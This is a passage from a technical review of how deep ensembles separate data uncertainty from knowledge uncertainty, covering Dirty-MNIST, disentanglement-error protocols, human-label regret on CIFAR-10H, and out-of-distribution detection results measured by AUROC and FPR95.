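On this dataset, Mukhoti and colleagues found that a single network's entropy, also called softmax entropy, can take any value on clothing.

Their explanation starts from the sum of the two uncertainties. Suppose a shoe and a scrawl have about the same total uncertainty, but the shoe has more knowledge uncertainty. Then the shoe must have less data uncertainty, which is the members' average entropy. So when an ensemble works as intended, at least one member has lower entropy on the shoe than on the scrawl, and would rank the shoe as less uncertain if used alone. In general, if the shoe's knowledge uncertainty is higher by $\delta$ and the totals differ by at most $\varepsilon$, at least one member's entropy is lower on the shoe by $\delta - \varepsilon$ or more.

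In the three-digit classifier example, the shoe on which the members contradicted each other had a total uncertainty of 1.099 and a knowledge uncertainty of 0.903. The scrawl with mild disagreement had 0.777 and 0.056. So $\delta$ is $0.903 - 0.056 = 0.847$, $\varepsilon$ is $1.099 - 0.777 = 0.322$, and some member's entropy must be at least $0.847 - 0.322 = 0.525$ lower on the shoe than on the scrawl. The second member's entropy is 0.581 lower, at 0.196 on the shoe and 0.777 on the scrawl.

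The argument only shows that some members get the order wrong. Others may get it right, and a developer with a single network can't tell which kind it is. In three network designs trained on Dirty-MNIST, softmax entropy separated the digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.84. Half of those digits were clear. If the clothing always scored above the clear ones, it scored above the ambiguous ones only about two-thirds of the time. All three networks were well calibrated on digits, with average errors of 2.1 to 2.3 percentage points, so good calibration gave no warning. (A score based on how unusual an image's internal features are reached 0.999 in one of the three designs.)

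The difference also matters for choosing which images to label. Mukhoti and colleagues started with 20 labelled clear digits and let each method pick five more at a time, up to 300. When all the available images were clear, an ensemble of three networks needed 185 labels to reach 90% accuracy when it chose by total uncertainty and 155 when it chose by knowledge uncertainty. They then offered 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. A single network choosing by softmax entropy never got beyond about 50% accuracy, because ambiguous images have high entropy but are of little use for training. Choosing by the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty was one of the two best methods, and choosing by its total uncertainty did worse.

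### Recent results on Dirty-MNIST

Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, call Dirty-MNIST the main community standard for evaluating both kinds of uncertainty in Bayesian networks. Their protocol uses AUROC to measure how well data uncertainty separates ambiguous digits from clear ones, and how well knowledge uncertainty separates clothing from all the digits. It also plots every test image with data uncertainty on the horizontal axis and knowledge uncertainty on the vertical axis. Ideally, clear digits gather at the bottom left, ambiguous digits lie along the horizontal axis and clothing lies along the vertical axis. Borras and colleagues used the protocol to check a compression method, and found that storing the networks' weights with 4 bits each cut memory up to eightfold with little damage to either uncertainty estimate.

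Klein, who worked on the same project, gives numbers for uncompressed networks. All of them trained on clear and ambiguous digits together:

| Network | Method | Accuracy | AUROC, clothing against digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 100 units | Posterior sampling | 95.8% | 0.99 |
| One hidden layer of 100 units | Variational inference | 96.6% | 0.75 |
| LeNet-5, a small image network | Variational inference | 97.9% | 0.93 |

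Variational inference takes less compute. It fits a separate normal distribution to each weight and samples networks from these distributions. On the smaller network, it failed because it split the uncertainty wrongly between data and knowledge. Many images of clothing had high entropy within each sampled network but little disagreement between networks, so they looked like ambiguous digits.

Even in the run that scored 0.99, the clothing had high data uncertainty as well as high knowledge uncertainty, so it fell in the upper right of the plot instead of the ideal position along the vertical axis. Klein calls this an incorrect attribution. It does no harm for most uses, because data uncertainty has no correct value for an image of a shoe, and a rule that checks knowledge uncertainty first would still send the image to a person.

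Scores from different papers may not be comparable. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) also trains on Dirty-MNIST and tests on Fashion-MNIST, but its test set has 10,000 clear and 60,000 ambiguous digits, while the original test set has 10,000 of each. Suppose a model's total uncertainty ranks clothing above clear digits 99% of the time and above ambiguous digits 60% of the time. The same model's AUROC would be 0.795 on the original mixture and 0.656 on the newer one. Reporting separate AUROCs for clear and ambiguous digits avoids the problem.

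### What a pass does not show

In two dimensions, a ring of points can surround three spirals because an input can be unfamiliar in only a few directions. Images can differ from the digits in countless ways, so no collection of practical size can surround them. For CIFAR-10, Malinin and colleagues used CIFAR-100 photographs in place of the ring. These cover some kinds of unfamiliar image but not others.

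A good method can also fail on data with few dimensions. The three networks that were confident far from the two moons come from the same paper as five larger networks that distinguished CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.97. A bad map in two dimensions is therefore a reason to look for the cause before giving up on the ensemble.

The groups in these tests are also unusually distinct. Every image in the Dirty-MNIST test is a clear digit, a blend of two digits or a piece of clothing. The test has no rare styles of 7, and no images that are both ambiguous and unfamiliar, as a badly blurred face can be. On photographs, the estimates of data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty separate far less. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a large 2024 benchmark in which the two estimates ranked CIFAR-10 images in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of at least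 0.88 across the methods compared. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, the correlation was 0.985 for a pretrained network and 0.312 for one trained from scratch. So an ensemble that passes the Dirty-MNIST test may still give two nearly redundant scores on photographs if its members start from a pretrained network.

Finally, the designer knows where the gaps are and can adjust the network until the map looks right. Such adjustments may transfer poorly to other problems. In Klein's experiments, the sigmoid networks that were overconfident around the two moons gave smooth, realistic uncertainty on another artificial problem, a noisy sine curve with gaps in the data. A summary score can also hide a failure. On the sine curve, Klein measured how closely knowledge uncertainty followed the sparsity of the training points. The design with the highest correlation, 0.97, visibly underestimated the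 uncertainty in the gaps, because correlation ignores the overall size of the values.

A developer can guard against this by fixing the network design, training settings and number of members before drawing any map. The developer can then move the gap, widen the overlap and add a small cluster of rare points inside the training region, and check that the bright areas move with the data.

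## Varying the amount of data and the label noise

Nobody can calculate the true data uncertainty of a photograph, unlike that of a point drawn from known distributions. But a developer can control how much uncertainty of each kind the training set causes. Training on fewer images raises knowledge uncertainty without making any image more ambiguous. Giving some training images random labels raises data uncertainty by making the labels less predictable, without changing the images or their number. If an ensemble separates the two kinds of uncertainty, training on fewer images should change only its estimate of knowledge uncertainty, and adding random labels should change only its estimate of data uncertainty.

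In their February 2026 paper, de Jong and colleagues turn this idea into a protocol. They retrain each model many times in two experiments:

- **Less data.** They train on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the examples, with the same mix of classes each time. As the data grow, the knowledge estimate should fall and the data estimate should stay level.
- **Noisier labels.** They shuffle the labels of 0% to 100% of the training examples, in steps of 10%. As the noise grows, the data estimate should rise and the knowledge estimate should stay roughly level, except at the extremes.

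The calculation for a single region of 1s and 7s supports the second expectation, because knowledge uncertainty there depended mainly on the number of labels and very little on how they were split between 1 and 7.

Smaller training sets get proportionally more passes through the data. When de Jong and colleagues kept the number of passes fixed on the Two Moons data, networks with few training examples underfitted. The networks' decision boundaries were too simple, and their estimates of data uncertainty were too high because they had trained too little.

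### Consistency and orthogonality

An estimate of knowledge or data uncertainty is consistent if it changes with the source of uncertainty it is meant to measure. It is orthogonal if it does not change with the other source when the two sources are unrelated. De Jong and colleagues argue that an estimate separates the two kinds of uncertainty only if it is both consistent and orthogonal.

Most earlier evaluations checked consistency alone, and total uncertainty can pass that check. Let $U_d$ and $U_k$ be the true data and knowledge uncertainty, and suppose a method reports their sum as its estimate of each. The covariance of this sum with the data uncertainty is

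$$\mathrm{Cov}(U_d+U_k,\,U_d)=\mathrm{Var}(U_d)+\mathrm{Cov}(U_d,U_k),$$

which is positive unless the two sources strongly oppose each other. The same holds for knowledge uncertainty. Both estimates are therefore consistent, even though they are the same number.

The protocol needs a stand-in for the true uncertainties, which nobody can observe. De Jong and colleagues use the loss of accuracy, attributing it to knowledge uncertainty in the first experiment and to data uncertainty in the second. With $u_d$ and $u_k$ for the two estimates and $r$ for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, their Uncertainty Disentanglement Error is

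$$\tfrac14\Big(|r(u_d,U_d)-1|+|r(u_k,U_k)-1|+|r(u_d,U_k)|+|r(u_k,U_d)|\Big).$$

Perfect separation gives a score of 0. A method that reported total uncertainty as both estimates, with that total following the loss of accuracy exactly, would get $(0+0+1+1)/4=0.5$. Two estimates unrelated to anything would also get 0.5, so a score near 0.5 means the method has not separated the two kinds of uncertainty.

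### Results by method and dataset

De Jong and colleagues tested four ways of producing several predictions per input. Each deep ensemble had ten networks. Dropout used 50 runs of one network, and DropConnect switched off individual weights instead of units. Flipout learned a normal distribution for each weight in the fully connected layer near the output. The datasets were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, a small table of wine measurements, and brain recordings of people imagining movement.

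They also compared the entropy formula with "Gaussian logits", in which each network predicts a mean and a variance for its raw scores. The average variance represents data uncertainty, and the spread of the means represents knowledge uncertainty. The table gives the error for each method, and lower is better.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Wine | Brain recordings | Average | Average with Gaussian logits |
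|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.295 | 0.294 | 0.645 | 0.608 | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| DropConnect | 0.331 | 0.320 | 0.373 | 0.811 | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout | 0.312 | 0.354 | 0.337 | 0.448 | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.454 | 0.531 | 0.434 | 0.590 |

No method had an error close to zero. With Gaussian logits, the average error was above 0.5 for every method, mainly because the estimate of knowledge uncertainty rose with label noise almost as fast as the estimate of data uncertainty. Flipout had the lowest average error, although De Jong and colleagues call deep ensembles the best method.

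The correlations behind the scores show where the deep ensembles failed. Each is a correlation with the loss of accuracy.

| Dataset | Less data: knowledge estimate (ideal 1) | Less data: data estimate (ideal 0) | Noisier labels: data estimate (ideal 1) | Noisier labels: knowledge estimate (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.958 | −0.902 | 0.927 | 0.312 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.996 | −0.763 | 0.991 | 0.561 |
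| Wine | 0.928 | −0.842 | 0.960 | 0.700 |
| Brain recordings | 0.976 | −0.965 | 0.996 | 0.932 |

Both estimates were consistent on all four datasets, and neither was orthogonal on any of them. The data estimate fell when training examples were scarce, although the test inputs were as ambiguous as before. This is probably because networks trained for many passes on few examples make confident but conflicting predictions, which gives high disagreement and low average entropy. This kind of trade-off follows from Wimmer and colleagues' objection to splitting a fixed total into two parts. When the training set is small, a scrawl may get estimates more like a shoe's, and a rule that checks knowledge uncertainty first would treat it as unfamiliar.

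Label noise also raised the estimate of knowledge uncertainty. The effect was mild on CIFAR-10, but on the brain recordings this estimate rose almost in step with the estimate of data uncertainty. So if a hospital has a few hundred noisy recordings, high disagreement within the ensemble doesn't necessarily mean that a patient is unfamiliar.

Correlation measures how steadily an estimate rises or falls, regardless of the size of the change. If label noise raised the knowledge estimate from 0.100 to 0.104 nats in even steps, the correlation would be 1, the same as for a tenfold rise in even steps. An estimate that rose and then fell by the same amount could have a correlation of zero even though it changed. Developers who run this test should plot both estimates in nats alongside the score. De Jong and colleagues add that the score describes averages over a dataset, so a good score doesn't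 guarantee that the two uncertainties are separated on individual inputs.

### ImageNet and fine-tuned networks

The full protocol requires retraining a model 54 times, or 540 times for an ensemble of ten. For ImageNet, de Jong and colleagues used only four training set sizes (25% to 100%) and four noise levels (0% to 75%), and trained one ensemble of three networks from random starting weights at each setting.

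Varying the amount of data and the label noise produced the clearest partial success. With the entropy formula, the knowledge estimate had a correlation of 0.974 with its own source and only 0.015 with label noise, so it was both consistent and orthogonal. The data estimate followed label noise almost perfectly, but it also had an absolute correlation of 0.947 with the loss of accuracy from having less data. The overall error was 0.248. Measuring disagreement by pairwise KL or by the variance of the predictions gave larger errors, 0.419 and 0.407, because those knowledge estimates rose or fell with label noise. The result is encouraging for anyone who needs only the knowledge estimate, but each correlation was computed from four points in a single run.

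De Jong and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of an ImageNet-trained network on CIFAR-10. This ensemble's error was 0.545, slightly worse than reporting total uncertainty twice, while an ensemble trained from scratch had an error of 0.332. (The first table has 0.415 for CIFAR-10, probably because it averages the errors of separate runs instead of averaging the correlations first.) With fine-tuning, the knowledge estimate's correlation with the loss of accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.985 in the noise experiment. In the data experiment, the data estimate's correlation rose from −0.902 to 0.904.

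The copies also disagreed very little. They all started from the same weights, and members that share part of their training lose much of their disagreement, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found in language models. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether fine-tuning members from separately pretrained networks would work better. *Not Just How Much, But Where* reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of Bayesian network. It added label noise and tested both mutual information and a version that splits it by class. The per-class version was less sensitive to noise in networks trained end to end, but both measures got worse when the networks reused pretrained weights.

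### Do the two estimates rank images in the same order?

A different test, which needs no retraining, computes both estimates for each test image and checks whether they rank the images in the same order. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), applied it to twelve methods that produce several predictions, or a distribution of predictions, for each image. The rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78 for all twelve methods on ImageNet and at least 0.88 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. Adding slightly corrupted images, which should mainly raise knowledge uncertainty, hardly lowered the correlations on ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues concluded that the two estimates capture the same notion of uncertainty in practice.

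De Jong and colleagues reply that such correlations prove nothing, because the true uncertainties may occur together. Ambiguous photographs may also be rare in the training set, for example. If each estimate is a multiple of its true value plus unrelated error, $u_d=\alpha U_d+e_d$ and $u_k=\beta U_k+e_k$, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(u_d,u_k)=\alpha\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}(U_d,U_k).$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive, good estimates must be correlated whenever the true values are correlated. They say a high correlation on ImageNet is a sign of a well-calibrated model.

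Their equation also limits how high the correlation can be. Dividing by the standard deviations gives

$$r(u_d,u_k)=r(U_d,U_k)\times r(u_d,U_d)\times r(u_k,U_k).$$

The last two factors are at most 1, so good estimates cannot be more strongly correlated than the true uncertainties. A correlation of 0.9 between the estimates need not indicate mixing if the true correlation is 0.9 or more, but it is a sign of mixing if the true correlation is 0.4. The reply therefore holds only if the true correlation is high enough, and de Jong and colleagues did not measure it.

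Mucsányi and colleagues accepted that some correlation is unavoidable and tried to estimate it. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 both have versions in which several people labelled each image, so they compared the spread of the human labels with each model's knowledge estimate. The rank correlation was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10. One method that reached 0.39 on CIFAR-10 had a correlation above 0.99 between its own two estimates. The correlations with the human labels may be too low, because errors in the knowledge estimate reduce them, as the equation shows.

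### Comparing estimates with repeated human labels

In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) used human labels for both sides of the comparison, mainly from CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If 30 people label a picture a cat and 20 a dog, the researchers treat 60% cat and 40% dog as the true probabilities, and the entropy of those probabilities as the data uncertainty.

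They measure missing knowledge by the regret, the penalty a model could have avoided by predicting the true probabilities. With log loss, the regret is the KL divergence from the human probabilities to the model's prediction. Mutual information estimates the regret. If the ensemble members were exact samples from the posterior, it would equal the expected regret under that posterior.

On CIFAR-10H, the median rank correlation between true data uncertainty and regret across methods was 0.87. This is probably partly because the networks trained on a single label per image, which teaches them to be confident even about ambiguous pictures. A network that gives 99% to cat has a regret of 0.01 nats if everyone says cat, but 1.18 nats if 40% of people say dog. The correlation was weaker on eight other image collections, including plankton and tree species, where it ranged from −0.16 to 0.62 for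 networks trained on the full set of votes.

The two studies get such different values for CIFAR-10 partly because they measure missing knowledge differently. Mucsányi and colleagues used disagreement between a model's predictions, while the other study used regret, which includes errors that every member shares. Mucsányi and colleagues also measured something close to regret, the distance between the human labels and a central prediction. The rank correlation between this distance and the spread of the human labels was above 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.45 and 0.52 on ImageNet.

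De Jong and colleagues are therefore right that a high correlation on CIFAR-10 doesn't prove that a method has failed. In the tests by Paplhám and colleagues, the deep ensemble's two estimates had a correlation of 0.77, below the 0.87 for the true values. But eight of the fourteen methods had correlations above 0.87, and one reached 0.999. The equation can't account for correlations that high unless the estimates mix the two kinds of uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues' argument is weaker on ImageNet, because even the highest estimate of the true correlation there, 0.52, is well below 0.78. The benchmark's ImageNet networks also started from pretrained weights, and de Jong and colleagues found worse separation in a pretrained ensemble than in one trained from scratch. Their own success in separating the two uncertainties on ImageNet doesn't resolve the disagreement, because they measured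 averages over the dataset and the benchmark compared individual images.

Human votes are an imperfect measure of data uncertainty. With fifty votes, an even split has a standard error of seven percentage points. De Jong and colleagues chose not to use human votes because people may disagree about an image when its decisive feature is hard to find, and a better model could learn to find it. In that case the votes overstate the data uncertainty.

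### How fourteen methods rank

To score a method, Paplhám and colleagues sort the test images by its knowledge estimate and accept those with the lowest. They calculate the average regret of the accepted images at every acceptance rate, then scale the result so that 0 is the best possible order and 1 is a random one. They then rank the same methods on three common tasks: abstaining on images the model is likely to get wrong, detecting OOD images and choosing images to label.

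The table gives the ranks of seven of the fourteen methods on CIFAR-10, using log loss where a loss is needed. The OOD images come from CIFAR-100. An evidential network and NatPN are single networks that return a Dirichlet distribution. SWAG samples networks from a normal distribution fitted to the weights from late in training, and DDU scores how unusual the network's internal features are for an image.

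| Method | Finding regret | Abstaining | Detecting OOD images | Choosing labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| SWAG | 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| DDU | 5 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| Laplace approximation | 7 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout (10% of units) | 10 | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| NatPN | 14 | 14 | 14 | 11 |

The deep ensemble was the best at detecting OOD images and choosing labels, but eighth at finding regret. The regret rankings from two random seeds had a correlation of 0.93, so chance differences between training runs don't explain this difference. The regret ranking had a correlation of 0.18 with the rankings for OOD detection and for choosing labels, but 0.96 with the ranking for abstaining.

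The evidential network was best at ranking its own errors by regret, but it didn't have the least regret. Its scaled score was 0.153, against 0.478 for the deep ensemble, where lower is better. The scaling removes the size of the errors. Without it, the evidential network came last, at 0.814 nats against 0.136 for the deep ensemble, because its probabilities were so far from the human votes. Under Brier loss, the evidential network fell to thirteenth at finding regret and the deep ensemble rose to fourth.

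The data estimate sorted the images by regret at least slightly better than the knowledge estimate for thirteen of the fourteen methods, including the deep ensemble (0.450 against 0.478). This fits the explanation that these networks are most overconfident on ambiguous images. It also means that a developer can't assume the knowledge estimate is the best at finding errors caused by missing knowledge.

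### Why the rankings differ between tasks

Paplhám and colleagues show that each task has a different ideal score, so even perfect estimates would rank images differently:

- **Finding regret** calls for the true regret at each image.
- **Abstaining** calls for the model's full expected penalty, which is data uncertainty plus regret.
- **Detecting OOD images** calls for the ratio between an image's probability under the unfamiliar source and its probability under the familiar one. Labels play no part in it.
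- **Choosing labels** calls for the expected improvement over all inputs after retraining with the new label.

Which of two images a system should reject first can depend on whether it abstains to avoid errors or looks for reducible errors. Suppose people split evenly between cat and dog on one image and the model predicts exactly that split, so the data uncertainty is 0.69 nats and the regret is zero. On the other image, everyone says cat but the model gives cat only 55%, so the data uncertainty is zero and the regret is 0.60 nats. The system should reject the evenly split image first if it abstains to avoid errors, and the other first if it looks for reducible errors.

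Regret is a poor guide to which images to label. The model may be badly wrong about a 7 with a bar through its stem, but if barred 7s are very rare, labelling one improves few other predictions. Paplhám and colleagues tested this by choosing the images with the highest true regret, which can be calculated only from the human votes. On most of the collections, such as plankton and tree species, the retrained models were about as accurate as with randomly chosen images, or less accurate. On a set of faces with votes on apparent age, choosing by regret lowered the error by 2.8% or 7.5%, depending on the training labels.

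Finally, they asked whether having two estimates helps a system that must limit both its total errors and its regret. They prove that the ideal score for this is a weighted sum of the true data uncertainty and regret, so two good estimates could in principle serve every such trade-off. On CIFAR-10H, the best weighted sum of a method's two estimates came a median of only 6% closer to the ideal, across methods, than its best single estimate. On most of the datasets, a small gain is weak evidence that the estimates are poor, because total error and regret rank the images in nearly the same order and one score is almost enough. The orders were clearly different on two datasets, one of pig photographs and one of tree species, but the gain was still only 4% and 9%, and the methods stayed far from the ideal.

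## Testing knowledge uncertainty as a detector of unfamiliar inputs

Paplhám and colleagues ranked the deep ensemble first of fourteen methods at detecting OOD images. Their ranking compares methods, so it doesn't show which of an ensemble's own scores a developer should use. Knowledge uncertainty should be the best score if members disagree on an unfamiliar input such as a shoe and agree on an ambiguous scrawl. On photographs, however, it has often done no better than total uncertainty, and sometimes much worse.

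### The protocol

The test measures how well a score places unfamiliar images above familiar ones:

1. Train the ensemble on one dataset and keep in-domain test images that no member has seen.
2. Collect several OOD sets, from similar to the training data to very different, and check that none of them contains a training class.
3. Crop, resize and normalise all the images in the same way.
4. Calculate the total, data and knowledge uncertainty of every image, and also the entropy of each member on its own.
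5. Calculate the AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% for each score on each OOD set.
6. Repeat with newly trained ensembles to see how much the results vary.

Xia and Bouganis (2022) give a good example of the second step in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their in-domain images came from 200 ImageNet classes. Their nine OOD sets included other ImageNet classes chosen for their similarity, nature photographs, textures, colonoscopy video frames and random noise.

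The AUROC compares every OOD image with every in-domain image. If the $n$ in-domain images have scores $s_i$ and the $m$ OOD images have scores $t_j$, it is

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\mathbf{1}[t_j > s_i] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[t_j = s_i]\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose four digits have knowledge uncertainties of 0.01, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.36, and three pictures of clothing have 0.05, 0.32 and 0.95. The pictures of clothing score higher than two, three and four of the digits, so the AUROC is 9/12, or 0.75.

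The false-positive rate at 95%, or FPR95, measures a detector's performance at a single threshold, the one at which it correctly recognises 95% of one group, called the positive class. FPR95 is the share of the other group that the detector mistakes for the positive class at that threshold, so lower is better.

The choice of positive class can change FPR95 a great deal. Suppose 90% of the OOD images score above every in-domain image, and the other 10% have the same distribution of scores as the in-domain images. The AUROC is 0.95. If the in-domain images are the positive class, a threshold that accepts 95% of them also accepts 9.5% of the OOD images, so FPR95 is 9.5%. If the OOD images are the positive class, the detector has to catch 95% of them, including half of those that score like in-domain images. The threshold that does so also rejects half of the in-domain images, so FPR95 is 50%.

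The AUROC is the same under both conventions. Malinin and colleagues, Mukhoti and colleagues, Hofman and colleagues and Christensen and colleagues reported it but not the FPR95. Xia and Bouganis reported both, but their main text doesn't name the positive class, so their FPR95 values are useful mainly for comparing scores with each other.

Neither measure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. In the example above, a threshold that accepts 95% of in-domain images flags the other 5% and 90.5% of the OOD images. If one image in five is unfamiliar, 82% of the flagged images are unfamiliar, but if one in a hundred is, only 15% are.

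### Why the test needs all three scores

Total uncertainty is the sum of data and knowledge uncertainty, but its AUROC can't be calculated from their AUROCs. Adding data uncertainty to knowledge uncertainty lowers the AUROC if many in-domain images are ambiguous, because those images then score as high as the unfamiliar ones. It raises the AUROC if individual ensemble members tend to be unsure of unfamiliar images.

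Comparing the scores also shows why detection works. In the expected pattern, each member is confident about the shoe, so the shoe's data uncertainty is as low as a clear digit's, and data uncertainty should be a useless detector. If data uncertainty does detect unfamiliar images well, the individual members are unsure about them rather than confident in conflicting answers. Total uncertainty can have a high AUROC in both situations, so a developer who looked only at that score could wrongly conclude that the members disagree.

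Each member's own entropy provides a baseline for the ensemble's disagreement. Five networks take five times as much compute as one, so their disagreement isn't very useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs if a single network's entropy does it better.

Few studies make all of these comparisons. Malinin et al. and Mukhoti et al. reported total and knowledge uncertainty for their ensembles, but not data uncertainty. Hofman et al. compared only measures of knowledge uncertainty. Xia and Bouganis reported all three scores and included single networks, so their results are the easiest to interpret.

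### One hundred networks in 2019

In an early large test, Malinin and colleagues trained 100 VGG-16 networks on each of three photograph collections: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. The OOD images came from the other collections or from LSUN, a set of scene photographs. The table gives AUROCs, with the ensemble's error on in-domain images in brackets.

| Training data | OOD set | One network | Total | Knowledge |
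|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.2%) | LSUN | 0.913 | 0.945 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 (6.2%) | TinyImageNet | 0.889 | 0.918 | 0.914 |
| CIFAR-100 (26.3%) | LSUN | 0.756 | 0.824 | 0.884 |
| CIFAR-100 (26.3%) | TinyImageNet | 0.705 | 0.766 | 0.817 |
| TinyImageNet (36.6%) | LSUN | 0.675 | 0.697 | 0.693 |
| TinyImageNet (36.6%) | CIFAR-100 | 0.717 | 0.752 | 0.788 |

The ensemble beat the single network on every pair. Knowledge uncertainty performed as well as total uncertainty when the training data were CIFAR-10 and clearly better when they were CIFAR-100.

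Malinin and colleagues attribute the ties partly to the training data. Photographs in CIFAR-10 are rarely ambiguous, so in-domain images score near zero on both measures, and an unfamiliar image stands out on either one. Mukhoti and colleagues make the same argument about carefully selected datasets in general.

The other rows only partly support this explanation. The high error on TinyImageNet suggests that its classes overlap more than those of CIFAR-100, although networks also make errors for other reasons. Knowledge uncertainty should therefore have had its largest lead on TinyImageNet, but it led by 0.036 when the OOD images came from CIFAR-100 and trailed by 0.004 when they came from LSUN. The in-domain images were the same in both rows, so their ambiguity can't explain why knowledge uncertainty led in one and trailed in the other. Malinin and colleagues also describe all their image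 collections as having little data uncertainty, which makes the lead of 0.060 on CIFAR-100 against LSUN hard to explain by ambiguity.

A similar experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues gave the opposite result. They trained five VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-100 and used TinyImageNet as the OOD set. Total uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.787 and knowledge uncertainty 0.763, compared with 0.766 and 0.817 for the 100 networks. One likely reason is that five networks give a much noisier estimate of disagreement than 100 do. The training also differed, and the five-member ensemble was more accurate (77.8% against 73.7%).

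Mukhoti and colleagues tested four other designs. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, total and knowledge uncertainty were within 0.01 of each other in 13 of 15 comparisons, and knowledge uncertainty was ahead in only four. This fits the idea that the choice hardly matters when few images are ambiguous. With CIFAR-100, the better measure depended mostly on the network design. Knowledge uncertainty did better in both comparisons for three of the five designs, and total uncertainty did better in both for the other two. The gap ranged from 0.039 in favour of knowledge uncertainty to 0.076 in favour of total uncertainty.

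### Five networks on ImageNet photographs

Xia and Bouganis trained five ResNet-50 networks that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble misclassified 16.3% of the in-domain images, and the average member misclassified 19.0%. The table gives the AUROCs for four of the OOD sets and the mean over all nine.

| OOD set | One network's entropy | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
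| Similar ImageNet classes | 0.782 | 0.797 | 0.798 | 0.779 |
| Caltech objects | 0.861 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.838 |
| Open Images photographs | 0.862 | 0.881 | 0.883 | 0.835 |
| iNaturalist nature photographs | 0.896 | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.820 |
| Mean of nine sets | 0.860 | 0.882 | 0.881 | 0.835 |

Knowledge uncertainty performed worst in every row, behind even the entropy of a single network. Its mean FPR95 was 79%, compared with 62% for the single network's entropy and 58% for total uncertainty. On the nature photographs, its FPR95 was 90%, compared with 52% for data uncertainty. At 90%, knowledge uncertainty is useless as an alarm under either convention.

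The most informative result is the high AUROC for data uncertainty. Each network's predictions became less certain on unfamiliar photographs, and this accounted for nearly all of the detection. The networks did not make confident predictions that contradicted each other.

#### Why unsure members disagree so little

Xia and Bouganis explain the weakness of knowledge uncertainty by the success of data uncertainty, since members that are each unsure of an image can't contradict each other strongly. An example with made-up predictions shows how this upsets the ranking. Suppose five members classify three images:

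- **A familiar dog that could be either of two breeds.** Three members give 0.9 to one breed and 0.1 to the other, and two members do the reverse.
- **An unfamiliar insect that leaves every member unsure.** Each member spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. All five consider the same eight classes, and each adds two that no other member considers.
- **An unfamiliar object that every member gets confidently wrong.** Two members give 0.9 to a first class, two give 0.9 to a second and one gives 0.9 to a third. All of them put the remaining 0.1 on a fourth.

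| Image | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dog | 0.680 | 0.325 | 0.355 |
| Unfamiliar insect, members unsure | 2.625 | 2.303 | 0.322 |
| Unfamiliar object, members confident | 1.275 | 0.325 | 0.950 |

Knowledge uncertainty is lower for the insect than for the dog, although every member is far less sure of the insect. Data uncertainty easily separates the insect from the dog but doesn't separate the confidently misclassified object from the dog. Total uncertainty is higher for both unfamiliar images than for the familiar one. A collection of mostly insect-like cases would give AUROCs like those in the table.

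The explanation depends on how trained networks behave as well as on arithmetic. With 200 classes, each of the five members could spread its probability evenly over ten classes that no other member considers. Data uncertainty would still be 2.303, but knowledge uncertainty would be 1.609, the maximum for five members. For an unfamiliar insect, the networks probably all spread their probability over roughly the same familiar insects, which would keep knowledge uncertainty lower. Xia and Bouganis's plots are consistent with this, because OOD images with high data uncertainty had low knowledge uncertainty.

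They also compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same data uncertainty. If disagreement added information beyond data uncertainty, the unfamiliar images would have higher knowledge uncertainty. The values were nearly the same except on the textures, where the unfamiliar images scored slightly higher. That was also where total uncertainty did better than data uncertainty. Knowledge uncertainty varied much less from image to image than data uncertainty, so it had little influence on the total.

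#### Why the ensemble still helps

If disagreement isn't what detects unfamiliar images, an ensemble must do better than one network for another reason. Xia and Bouganis suggest treating each member as a separate detector with its own errors. One network may assign high entropy to an unfamiliar moth but too little to an unfamiliar fern, while another does the opposite. Averaging their entropies corrects some of the errors of both.

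Their formal argument converts each member's entropy into a probability that the image is unfamiliar. If $P_m$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to the correct answer (familiar or unfamiliar), then

$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m P_m\right) \le -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ln P_m.$$

If two members give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, their average of 0.6 has a penalty of 0.51, while their separate penalties average 0.65. The inequality guarantees that the averaged detector's log loss is no higher than the average of its members' log losses. It doesn't guarantee a higher AUROC or a better result than the best member. In the experiments, averaging the five entropies did raise the mean AUROC, from 0.860 to 0.881.

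This account predicts that averaging a better detector should work better still. Xia and Bouganis tried the energy score, which uses the network's raw class scores $v_k$ before it converts them to probabilities:

$$\text{energy} = -\ln\sum_k e^{v_k}.$$

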